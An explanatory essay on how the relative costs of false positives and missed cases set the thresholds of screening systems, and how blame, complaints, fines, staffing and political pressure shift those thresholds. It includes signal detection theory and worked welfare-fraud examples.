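# Who sets the cost of false positives, and how political pressure changes what an AI screening system aims at

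## What are the two kinds of error, and why does reducing one increase the other?

A screening system is a partly or fully automated procedure that sorts many cases into those to act on and those to leave alone. Tax offices use such systems to pick returns for audit, welfare agencies to look for fraud, and child protection services to decide which reports need a visit. All of these systems make mistakes, flagging some cases they should pass and passing some they should flag. Someone decides, openly or by default, how many wrongly flagged cases are as bad as one missed case. That number, the error-cost ratio, is as much a part of the system's objective as what the system is meant to detect. It also affects who is harmed by the mistakes, which gives elected officials, the press and organised interests reasons to try to change it.

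Homeland security agencies have used predictive algorithms to help decide which airport passengers get a fuller search and which names go on a watch list, as Scurich (2022) describes. The algorithm gives each passenger a score, and officials use it to decide whether to search the passenger more fully. There are four possible outcomes. Officials may search a dangerous passenger (a true positive, or hit) or let one through (a false negative, or miss). They may also search a harmless passenger (a false positive, or false alarm) or let one through (a true negative).

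Errors arise because the scores of the two groups overlap, and Scurich argues that they will overlap however accurate the algorithm is. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with a test for glaucoma, a disease that usually goes with high pressure inside the eye. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 must therefore come from a diseased eye and a reading of 5 from a healthy one. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so a doctor deciding whether to treat has to set a cutoff somewhere in that range.

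The line is the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. Lowering it means acting on weaker evidence. Swets and colleagues imagine a radiologist who orders further tests whenever the estimated probability of breast cancer exceeds 5 percent. At that threshold, she might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If she lowers the threshold to 2 percent, she might find 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly alarm 50 of every 100 women without cancer.

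This tradeoff follows from flagging cases that score above a threshold, however the two groups' scores are distributed. Lowering the threshold keeps every case already flagged and adds those that score between the new threshold and the old one. Where the groups' scores overlap, some of the added cases are real and some are not, so hits and false positives rise together. Raising the threshold reduces both.

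### Separating the evidence from the threshold

Signal detection theory, which has its roots in radar, provides the standard tools for describing the trade-off between the two kinds of error. In the 1950s, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors. Their colleague Spike Tanner applied their ideas to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli produce sensations. John Swets extended the theory to human decisions in general, and the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets* calls him the theory's intellectual father. The textbook he wrote with David Green in 1966 became the classic account.

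Signal detection theory separately measures how well the evidence distinguishes two groups and how much evidence the decision-maker requires before saying yes. A plain percentage of right answers mixes the two together. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of two volunteers who must say which of 50 faces they have seen before, when half are old and half are new. Volunteer A recognises 84 percent of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16 percent of the new ones. Volunteer B recognises 98 percent of the old faces but also claims to know half of the new ones. A gets 84 percent of the answers right and B gets 74 percent, even though their memories are equally good, because B requires less evidence before saying yes.

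The measure on which they tie is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the average scores of the two groups in units of the standard deviation that both groups share:

d′ = (mean score of true cases − mean score of the rest) / standard deviation

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to calculate d′ without the individual scores. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For A that is roughly 1 − (−1), and for B roughly 2 − 0, so both have a d′ of about 2.

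A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Each value of d′ has its own curve. *Signal Detection Theory* (Landy) explains that discrimination determines which curve a detector is on, and the threshold determines the point along it. The area under the curve measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Wixted considers the area often the more robust measure in applied work, because d′ assumes that the scores for both kinds of case are normally distributed with equal spread, and real data often depart from that.

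Psychologists call a low threshold "liberal", meaning lenient, and a high one "conservative", meaning strict. Decidables' online tutorial *Threshold and Bias* points out that the words have no political sense here.

Testing the scores on cases with known outcomes can show how well they discriminate, which is a question of fact. Choosing where on the curve to operate requires a value judgment about how bad each kind of error is, which the curve alone cannot provide. Once someone has made that judgment, a formula gives the best threshold. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, a 1992 article on social policy, attributes much needless dispute to the failure to separate these questions of fact and value.

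### A worked example

Suppose a welfare agency screens 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent and 98,000 are honest. The base rate, meaning the share of screened cases that are fraudulent, is 2 percent. Suppose also that the scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average is 0 for honest claims and 2 for fraudulent ones, so d′ is 2.

With the threshold at 1, midway between the averages, the system misses the 16 percent of fraudulent claims that score more than one standard deviation below their group's average. It also flags the 16 percent of honest claims that score more than one standard deviation above theirs. The agency catches about 1,683 frauds and flags about 15,550 honest people. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, is about 10 percent.

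If the agency raises the threshold one unit, to 2, half the frauds score above it, so the agency catches 1,000. Only 2.3 percent of honest claims score that high, about 2,230 people, and precision rises to 31 percent. The table also shows a threshold one unit below the midpoint and a better system with a d′ of 3.

| d′ | Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest people flagged | Precision |
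|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1,954 | 46 | 49,000 | 4% |
| 2 | 1 (midway) | 1,683 | 317 | 15,550 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,230 | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 (midway) | 1,866 | 134 | 6,550 | 22% |

At the midpoint the two error rates are equal, but the agency wrongly flags 49 people for every fraud it misses, because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. Nine out of ten people it flags there are honest, even though the system has a high area under the ROC curve, 0.92. If the base rate had been 20 percent, 57 percent of the people flagged at the same threshold would have been fraudulent. The percentage of correct decisions is also a poor guide, because an agency that flagged nobody would be right about 98 percent of claims, more than in any row of the table.

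The trade-off between the errors also changes. Moving from 0 to 1 spares about 120 honest people for each additional fraud missed, while moving from 1 to 2 spares only about 20. Whether either move is worthwhile depends on how much a wrongful flag harms a claimant, compared with how much a missed fraud costs the public.

With d′ fixed at 2, any change that lowers the errors in one column raises those in the other. Only the last row has fewer errors of both kinds than the midpoint, and achieving that requires better evidence. Swets and colleagues recommend statistical prediction rules, which use past cases with known outcomes to determine which facts predict what the screening is looking for and how much weight each should get. Developing these rules takes data, money and time, while an agency can change a threshold in a day.

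Mumpower and McClelland (2014), in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, treated the US child welfare system as a single detector, in which each referral of a child to the authorities counts as a positive. For every 1,000 children in 2009 there were 43.1 referrals, of which investigators substantiated 10.1. A separate national survey estimated that 17.1 per 1,000 children had suffered demonstrable harm from abuse or neglect, so the system missed 7.0. These figures give a d′ of 2.06, and Mumpower and McClelland put the practical maximum at about 4. The threshold was 0.8 units above the midpoint, and precision was 23 percent.

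The survey also used a wider definition, which included children in danger but not yet harmed and counted 39.5 children per 1,000 as maltreated. Under this definition, the same referrals give a d′ of 1.16, and the share of maltreated children whom the system found falls from 59 to 26 percent. Measured discrimination therefore depends partly on which children count as maltreated. The figures are also rough, because the survey data date from 2005 and 2006 and an allegation that investigators could not substantiate may still have been true.

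### Hammond's duality of error

Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, applied this reasoning to government in *Human Judgment and Social Policy* (1996). The book's subtitle, *Irreducible Uncertainty, Inevitable Error, Unavoidable Injustice*, lists the steps of his argument. Uncertainty is irreducible when nobody can remove it by the time someone has to act. A yes-or-no policy applied under such uncertainty will produce both false positives and false negatives, which Hammond called the duality of error. Both kinds of error harm people who did not deserve it, such as an innocent person who is searched or the victim of a guilty person whom the police let go. Any threshold therefore causes some injustice, and the choice of threshold determines how that injustice is divided between the two groups.

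Stewart (1999), in *Duality of error*, a set of lecture slides, discusses psychiatric emergency rooms. A patient admitted needlessly can lose a job, a home or custody of a child, while one released by mistake can commit suicide or become violent toward someone else. Admission rates at different institutions ran from under 10 percent to over 90. Differences between their patients may account for part of that spread, but psychiatrists also agreed only weakly about whom to admit (a correlation of 0.34). Stewart adds that where beds are scarce, the number of beds fixes the cut-off for admission. The budget then determines the balance between the two errors, even if nobody has considered that balance.

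The total amount of injustice can change. Better evidence reduces both kinds of error. Swets and colleagues note that an agency can set several thresholds with graded responses, so that a middling score leads to a further check and only a very high one to something drastic. Many false positives then do less harm to the people concerned. Stewart also lists new options that might remove some of the hardest trade-offs, and he warns that a fixed diagram leaves out how people respond to screening. Airport security, for example, deters some attackers and prompts others to develop countermeasures. Hammond's argument that injustice is unavoidable holds for a given body of evidence and a given set of possible actions, which is usually what an official has on the day of the decision.

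Hammond also predicted that political pressure would move the threshold back and forth, because each kind of error creates a constituency that wants less of it. When police search people on slight suspicion, the innocent people they search, and those who speak for them, press for a stricter standard. Once policy makers adopt one, more guilty people go free, and a constituency worried about security presses for a looser one. Weaver and Richardson's *Threshold Setting and the Cycling of a Decision Threshold* sets out this prediction and tests it by simulation.

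In the simplest version of Weaver and Richardson's model, the threshold does not keep swinging. When they moved it away from the point where protests from the two sides balanced, it drifted back and stayed there. Swings appeared when they let each constituency remember old grievances for years, or put a long delay between a policy decision and its effect, but even these swings died away. When people who had seen the opposite error could change sides, there were no swings at all. Weaver and Richardson acknowledge that they chose their parameters arbitrarily, and they suggest that a run of chance errors might keep pushing a real system out of balance.

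The model assumes that half the people are guilty and that policy makers respond equally to a protest from either side. Both assumptions matter a good deal for real screening. In the worked example, where fraud is rare, a threshold that left equal numbers of people aggrieved on each side would be about 2.25, and the agency would miss three frauds in five. Few governments would accept that, which suggests that policy makers do not in practice give every protest equal weight.

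Hammond's claim that the threshold swings back and forth is best treated as a hypothesis. A case history supports it if the threshold moves after publicity for the victims of one error and later moves back under pressure from the victims of the other. A case history counts against it if the threshold settles after the first correction, or if it moves in one direction and stays there because only one group of victims can make itself heard.

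## How does a judgement about costs become a threshold?

The formula for the best threshold comes from comparing the expected cost of flagging a case with that of passing it. Suppose an official has to decide about a claim that has a probability p of being fraudulent. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a miss, and assume for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. If she flags the claim, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. If she passes it, she is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

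(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule. She should flag the claim when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

At exactly that probability the two decisions cost the same.

If one miss is as bad as r false positives, the official should flag a case when the probability that it is a true positive is above 1/(1 + r). Elkan (2001) set out this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The costs can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. Only the ratio between the two costs matters, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of a medical screening test in which a miss is twice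 as bad as a false positive, which makes the threshold one third.

When one kind of error costs much more than the other, the rule can recommend acting on something that is probably false. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a college that offers extra support to students who may drop out. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support once a student's risk of dropping out passes 9 percent, even though most students at that level of risk will stay.

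Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to kidney transplant records from the United States in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* Nearly 30 percent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors there are never transplanted, often because finding a taker through the normal waiting list takes too long. Their system flags kidneys for placement outside the list. They assumed that bypassing the list needlessly is half as bad as failing to bypass it for a hard-to-place kidney, and left that ratio adjustable. The rule then flags a kidney when the chance that nobody will accept it within the first 100 offers exceeds one third. On past cases, excluding the lowest-quality kidneys, their most accurate model flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 hard-to-place kidneys and 1,870 of the 13,612 others.

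### Base rates and the value of being right

Many systems produce a raw score instead of a probability. For these, signal detection theory uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given score is among true cases than among the rest. Multiplying the odds of fraud before seeing the score by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. In terms of odds, the rule above is to flag when p/(1 − p) exceeds C_FP/C_FN. Putting the two together, the official should flag a claim when its likelihood ratio exceeds

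β = ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (C_FP / C_FN)

Correct decisions may also have a value. Swets and colleagues give the general formula, which they credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. With V_TN for the value of rightly passing a harmless case and V_TP for the value of catching a true one, it becomes

β = ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (V_TN + C_FP) / (V_TP + C_FN)

Each bracket is now the difference between getting that kind of case right and getting it wrong. Elkan's example is a bank that can refuse or approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these values, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud passes 23 percent,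 and a $1,000 payment when it passes 4 percent. All four values measure only what the bank gains or loses. A customer left at a hotel desk with no other way to pay might put the cost of a wrongful refusal well above $20.

The base rate can favor a different threshold than the costs do. In Swets and colleagues' example of inspecting aircraft wings for cracks, a miss endangers passengers and a false alarm only grounds a sound plane, so the costs favor a low threshold. But cracks are so rare that even a fairly strict threshold can ground an unworkable number of planes.

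According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers of HIV blood tests chose thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint, and left them unchanged when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. The estimated infection rate ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If costs were the same for both groups, the best β would be about 3,000 for the donors and nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. Swets and colleagues found no published reason for any of the thresholds.

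### What a scandal does to the threshold

Of the welfare agency's 100,000 claims, 2 percent are fraudulent, so the base-rate part of β is 98/2, or 49. With that example's two normal curves, a claim with score x has a likelihood ratio of e^(2x − 2). At the higher threshold of 2, the ratio is e², or about 7.4. That threshold is the best choice if 49 × (C_FP/C_FN) equals 7.4, which means that one missed fraud is as bad as about 6.6 false accusations.

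If newspapers expose a fraud ring that the agency had missed, and ministers come to regard each miss as twice as bad as before, the ratio rises from 6.6 to 13.3, β halves to 3.7, and the best threshold falls from 2.0 to about 1.65. With the same model and the same claimants, the agency then catches about 270 more frauds and accuses about 2,580 more honest people, and precision drops from 31 to 21 percent.

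| False accusations as bad as one missed fraud | Flag above a probability of | Threshold score | Frauds caught | Honest people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.95 | 344 | 158 |
| 6.6 | 13% | 2.00 | 1,000 | 2,230 |
| 13.3 | 7% | 1.65 | 1,271 | 4,810 |
| 49 | 2% | 1.00 | 1,683 | 15,550 |

Halving the cost of a false accusation would have had the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. An agency that stopped compensating people it had wrongly accused, and counted only its own expenses, could reach the third row even if there had been no fraud scandal.

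Better evidence makes the system less sensitive to such swings. Doubling the ratio lowers the threshold by 0.69 divided by d′, which is 0.35 here. With a d′ of 3, it would fall by 0.23, and the system would flag about 1,110 more honest people after the same scandal, instead of 2,580 more.

These calculations assume that the agency knows the true probability behind each score. It does if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 10 percent of the cases it scores at 10 percent turn out to be true cases, and likewise at other levels. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees* shows how the rule can fail without calibration. An overconfident model pushes its estimates towards 0 and 1, so a patient whose true risk is 40 percent may get an estimate of 23 percent. With a threshold of one third, the doctor would take no action, although the patient's true risk is above the threshold.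 *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) adds that if the cost ratio is fixed, scores need to be accurate only at the threshold, because elsewhere it is enough that they rank cases correctly. Accuracy at other scores becomes important when costs or base rates change and the threshold has to move.

### Where the ratio enters a working system

An agency can run a screening system for years without writing down C_FP or C_FN. Other choices, many of which look technical or clerical, then set the ratio between them. The examples that follow are invented and use the same welfare agency.

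One such choice is the label the model learns to predict. Suppose the agency trains its model on "any overpayment" instead of "deliberate fraud". A claimant who gave the wrong date for a pay rise counts as a true case, so the agency records a success when the system flags her. The reported number of false positives falls, even though the agency is accusing the same people. Some gap between the label and the real concern is hard to avoid. Pollack and colleagues, for example, want to prevent usable kidneys from being thrown away, but their model predicts whether anyone will accept a kidney within 100 offers.

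Engineers can also build the ratio into training by making the model's loss function penalise each missed fraud 6.6 times as heavily as each false positive. Elkan proved that, for a learning method that flags above 50 percent, changing the mix of training examples can serve the same purpose. The agency would train on all the frauds but only about 14,800 of its 98,000 honest claims. A score of 50 percent would then correspond to a true fraud probability of 13 percent. An official who saw the 50 percent setting would probably think it weighted the two errors equally. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the ratio afterwards, partly because rebalancing has little effect on some common learning methods. With his approach, an auditor can also find the ratio.

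Leaving the weights alone also implies a cost ratio. A team that picks its model by accuracy, the percentage of correct decisions, treats both errors as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness), with a share above half at both.

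Choosing the threshold is the most direct way to set the ratio, and software often supplies a default. The widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn flags cases above a probability of 50 percent unless the user changes the setting. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from scikit-learn, warns that this is probably not the best choice. In another scikit-learn example, an insurance company's costs lower the threshold to about 2 percent. If the welfare agency installed a well-calibrated model and kept the default, it would catch 344 of its 2,000 frauds, as in the first row of the table.

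Where a language model does the screening, the ratio may exist only as a sentence in its instructions, and the model may not follow it. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient was at high or low risk of diabetes. They stated in the instructions how many times worse one error was than the other, using 11 ratios and three wordings. The answers should have shifted towards "high" as the penalty for misses grew, and towards "low" as the penalty for false alarms grew. They did both in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording.

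Yamin and colleagues tested six newer, small models and found a similar weakness. When the models answered without working through the problem, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. The models also seldom detected when the instructions left out a cost, although training on examples corrected much of this. Both studies used models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Yamin and colleagues cite evidence that the leading commercial models are fairly consistent. An agency that types "a missed fraud is seven times as bad" into a prompt would still need to test whether the decisions change as they should.

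The period the training data come from can also shift the ratio. Suppose the agency trains its model on a year when a fraud ring was active and 6 percent of claims were fraudulent, then uses it in a normal year, when 2 percent are. Every estimate will be too high. A nominal threshold of 13 percent will flag claims whose true probability of fraud is as low as 4.6 percent, as though one missed fraud were as bad as 21 false accusations. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the estimates, but someone has to notice that the base rate has changed. Pollack and colleagues dealt with a related problem by leaving out the years that COVID-19 disrupted.

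The harm a false positive does depends partly on what happens after the flag. If a caseworker telephones each flagged claimant before stopping any money, the caseworker can catch many errors during the call. If the agency abolishes the call to save money but keeps the same threshold, each false positive does more harm, and the agency gives that harm no extra weight. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) shows that a limited budget for checks does the most good when spent on cases near the cut-off, where a check is most likely to change the decision. Pollack and colleagues follow a similar principle. Their system makes no recommendation when the uncertainty in its estimate is wide enough to change the answer, which happened for 6.5 percent of kidneys.

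The agency's default matters when flagged people don't respond. Suppose the agency writes to the 2,230 honest people it has flagged and stops payment unless they reply within two weeks. If 30 percent never open the letter, about 670 of them lose their income. If the agency instead continued payments until an officer made a decision, those people would keep their income in the meantime, though some fraudsters would also gain from the delay.

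The answers available to the system also matter. A system that can only answer "pay" or "stop" has no intermediate response to a doubtful claim, such as asking for a document. Even an available answer may go unused. Elkan, building on an observation by Margineantu, points out that the best policy never uses an answer that costs at least as much as another one whatever the truth is. If the agency disciplines officers who pass a fraudulent claim but never those who refer an honest one, an officer looking after her own interests will refer every claim. In the formula, a C_FP of zero gives a threshold of zero.

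Finally, the burden of proof affects what happens to honest claimants who are flagged. Suppose half of them no longer have payslips from five years ago and the agency has no other evidence. These 1,115 people keep their money if the agency must prove fraud, but end up in debt if they must prove their honesty. The model and its threshold are the same in both cases, so examining only those would not reveal the difference.

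### How staffing sets a threshold

Staff numbers can fix a threshold in the same way that scarce beds fix the cut-off for psychiatric admission. If the welfare agency has enough investigators for 3,230 cases a year, it takes the 3,230 highest scores, and the lowest of those scores, 2, becomes the threshold. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) shows that the best rule under such a limit is to act on the cases with the highest likelihood ratios until capacity is used up. This result is closely related to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows how to catch as many true cases as possible with a fixed rate of false alarms. The rule doesn't include costs because the number of staff sets the threshold instead of the cost ratio.

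Suppose the finance ministry then halves the number of investigators. The agency can take only 1,615 cases, so the threshold rises to 2.36. The system now catches 719 frauds instead of 1,000 and flags about 900 honest people instead of 2,230. A threshold of 2.36 would be best if one missed fraud were as bad as 3.2 false accusations, about half the earlier figure. The staffing cut therefore changes the threshold as much as deciding that false accusations are twice as serious, though the ministry may have considered only its budget.

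The ratio also changes if the amount of fraud changes while staffing stays the same. If the share of fraudulent claims doubled to 4 percent, more claims would have high scores, and the threshold would rise to about 2.16 because the number of investigators is fixed. Missed frauds would increase from 1,000 to about 2,250, and the implied ratio would fall to 2.4. An honest claimant with a score of 2.1 would be investigated in the normal year but not in the year of heavy fraud. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes the same dependence in services that ration help, such as housing for homeless people. When the budget is fixed and the agency serves people in order of rank, each new person near the top reduces the chances of those at the cut-off, whose own circumstances have not changed.

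Matching the number of flags to the number of staff can still be a mistake when people are free to ignore a flag. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) imagine 100 people who each have a 10 percent chance of asking for a service. The chance rises to 60 percent if the system flags them and invites them to apply. Flagging the 40 people with the greatest need produces 30 requests on average. If there are 40 places, ten go unfilled, and the programme should flag 60 people. If there are only 10 places, given out at random among those who ask, people with less need take places from people with more, and the programme does best by flagging 30. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40 percent of the benefit that the best threshold achieved.

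Limited capacity is a good reason to restrain a screening system. An agency that considered one missed fraud as bad as 49 false accusations would flag more than 17,000 claims. If it had investigators for only 3,230, it would have to skip its checks or leave people waiting. It could instead set the ratio first and then request the staff that the resulting threshold requires, which would at least bring the cost of each error into the budget debate. Automation can remove the capacity limit. If software sends the accusations and collects the debts, another flag costs the agency almost nothing, and staffing no longer keeps the threshold from falling to 1, where 15,550 honest people would get a letter.

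## Why do institutions fear one error more than the other?

The rule for the best threshold requires a cost for each kind of error, but it doesn't specify whose costs to count. An official deciding on a claim may care about both the claimant and the taxpayer, but she also risks a reprimand, a hostile newspaper story or a lost promotion. Those risks depend less on how much harm an error does than on whether anyone notices it and can hold her responsible. One kind of error is often much more likely to be noticed and blamed on an official, so an institution can strongly prefer the other before any engineer has chosen a threshold.

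Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, studied false positives and misses at NASA before and after it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. If a launch review is a screen for danger, grounding a safe shuttle is a false positive and launching an unsafe one is a miss. Before the accident, every delay cost NASA money and hurt its credibility, while launches that went ahead despite doubts had ended safely. Heimann argued that pressure to avoid needless delays made an unsafe launch more likely. After the accident, NASA feared an unsafe launch more than a needless delay, and no shuttle flew for 32 months.

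Heimann built on Martin Landau's work on redundancy, which means giving the same task to more than one unit in case one fails. The way managers combine the units' verdicts determines which error redundancy prevents. Suppose two reviewers, working independently, each approve 10 percent of unsafe launches and reject 10 percent of safe ones. If a launch needs both approvals, only 1 percent of unsafe launches go ahead, but 19 percent of safe ones don't. If one approval is enough, 19 percent of unsafe launches go ahead, but only 1 percent of safe ones don't. NASA could therefore shift the balance of errors by changing who had to sign off, even with the same reviewers and data.

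Heimann's later book, *Acceptable Risks* (1997), also covers the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines can be sold in the United States. Doctors can often identify the patients whom an approved drug injured, and those patients can testify before Congress. Patients who die while a useful drug awaits approval seldom learn that it would have helped them. The agency therefore had good reason to approve drugs slowly. That changed in the late 1980s, when AIDS activists began protesting on behalf of patients waiting for drugs.

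### Who complains

Agencies often learn of their mistakes from the people they have wronged. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, modelled what happens when only one kind of error produces complaints. Claimants will complain if an official wrongly refuses them, but not if she wrongly approves them.

Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that she should refuse a claim. If she refuses it, she has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If every wrongly refused claimant complains and her superiors investigate every complaint, her risk of a penalty is also 10 percent. If she approves the claim, she is probably making a mistake, but her superiors will discover it only if they check. If they check 5 percent of approvals, her risk is 90 percent of 5 percent, or 4.5 percent, so approving the claim is safer for her. To make an honest refusal the safer choice, they would have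 to check more than 11 percent of approvals. If she were only 70 percent sure, they would have to check 43 percent.

Superiors can also restore the balance by ignoring some complaints, or by letting officials take longer to decide so that they are surer. Prendergast shows that a well-run agency will do all of these things, even though they look like typical bureaucratic failings. Together they bias oversight against claimants, because superiors review wrongful refusals too rarely and approvals too often. Prendergast assumes that investigations always reveal the truth and that people complain only when an official has wronged them. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as press reports that American tax auditors became timid after Congress increased its oversight of them.

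Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, tested a related idea on data. In the model, a regulator must decide whether to be tough or generous towards an electricity company that knows its own costs. The company threatens to publicise the regulator's mistakes, but only when she has been too tough. A capable regulator can be tough without much fear because she is usually right. A less capable one is sometimes generous to protect herself, since nobody will expose a generous mistake.

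If regulators behave like this, those with longer terms should be tougher, because they have less reason to worry about their next job. A rival theory, that companies bribe regulators, predicts the reverse, because a bribe is worth more when the regulator will be in office longer. Leaver compared US state commissions between 1982 and 1990. When a company's costs had fallen sharply, moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a formal review of its prices by about 12 percentage points. The longer term made no difference when costs had risen sharply. Each extra year of term was also associated with slightly lower household electricity prices. These results count against the bribery theory, but they support Leaver's own theory less strongly, because commissioners with longer terms may know the job better. Leaver tried to allow for experience but had no data on individual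 commissioners.

In both models, officials err towards leniency because the person or company they might wrong is well informed and able to complain. In many screening systems, however, an honest claimant who is flagged may not know why, or may lack the money to appeal, while journalists and opposition politicians look for frauds the agency has missed. The same fear of criticism then pushes officials towards strictness.

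In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, argued that politicians and officials often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. He described three ways of avoiding blame: controlling how the public sees events, handing responsibility to someone else, and adopting procedures that leave little personal discretion to criticise. An agency that buys a contractor's risk model and automatically follows its flags is using the last two. Hood's theory may also help explain why so few agencies write down an error-cost ratio, since a statement that one missed fraud is as bad as seven false accusations would give critics something to quote after either kind of error. But the theory can explain both strictness and leniency, so it predicts little until one knows whose blame officials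 fear. After a child's death, for example, they mainly fear those who ask why nobody intervened.

### Errors that leave no record

Some errors produce no complaint because nobody can know that they happened. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its records show every borrower it should have refused but none of the applicants it should have accepted.

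*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) includes a way of counting costs that assigns none to refusals and counts only what happens after an approval. A bank can still make sensible decisions this way, because it earns interest on good loans. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 9, the bank should lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90 percent. A public agency earns no interest, so if its superiors also give it no credit for rightful approvals, it has reason to refuse every doubtful case, just as an officer who faces discipline only for passing frauds will refer every claim.

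What happens after a flag determines which error goes unrecorded. An airport search shows within minutes that a passenger was harmless, so security staff could count their false positives. But they don't learn that they let a dangerous passenger through unless that passenger causes a disaster. When a flag instead leads to refusal or detention, the false positives go unrecorded. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble, but she may read in the newspaper about a crime committed by a defendant she released.

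An agency's records also leave out people who never apply. *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) emphasises that a regulator's errors depend on which cases others choose to bring to it. If a benefit office becomes known for refusing people, some eligible people will stop applying, and even a perfect count of wrongful refusals will not include them.

### Fines for one error only

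Governments can also set the penalty for an error by law. Banks in the United States must report transactions they suspect are money laundering. The government can fine them for failing to report, but it does not fine them for reporting an honest customer. Takáts (2006) models how banks respond to such a rule in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*.

Suppose that filing a report costs a bank $100, that the authorities would discover and prosecute 1 percent of laundering without the bank's help, and that the fine for missing it is $1 million. If a transaction has a probability p of being laundering, not reporting it costs the bank an expected p × 1% × $1 million, which exceeds $100 when p is above 1 percent. If the government raises the fine to $10 million, the bank should report anything with a probability above 0.1 percent. Neither threshold reflects the customer's trouble or the investigators' time,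 because the bank bears neither.

A short report cannot convey exactly how suspicious the bank was, so investigators can't easily separate the strong cases from the weak ones. In the extreme case, a bank reports everything and investigators learn nothing from its reports. Takáts therefore recommended lower fines, or a fee for each report. In the example above, a fee of $900 would bring the threshold back to 1 percent despite the larger fine. The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more, and any given fine will put more pressure on the bank.

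American figures fit the theory. Fines by the Treasury's financial crimes office for neglecting these reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering fell after peaking in 1999. But the September 11 attacks changed the priorities of both investigators and banks, so a few years of national totals cannot show that excess reporting caused the decline.

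Better-controlled evidence from Italy partly conflicts with this. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Banks reported more after inspections, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This result is compatible with Takáts's model, in which a bank that faces no penalty has no reason to look for laundering. Moderate pressure can make banks look harder, while heavier pressure mostly lowers their threshold for reporting. The two studies differ on which effect is stronger in practice, and the answer may vary between countries.

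A bank that worries about a customer can also close the account, which costs it only that customer's business. In August 2025 President Trump raised the potential cost of some closures with an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. He was responding to complaints of "debanking", meaning that banks had turned customers away because of their politics, religion or lawful line of work. He told regulators to look for banks that had done this and penalise them, with fines if necessary, and to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a risk in its own right.

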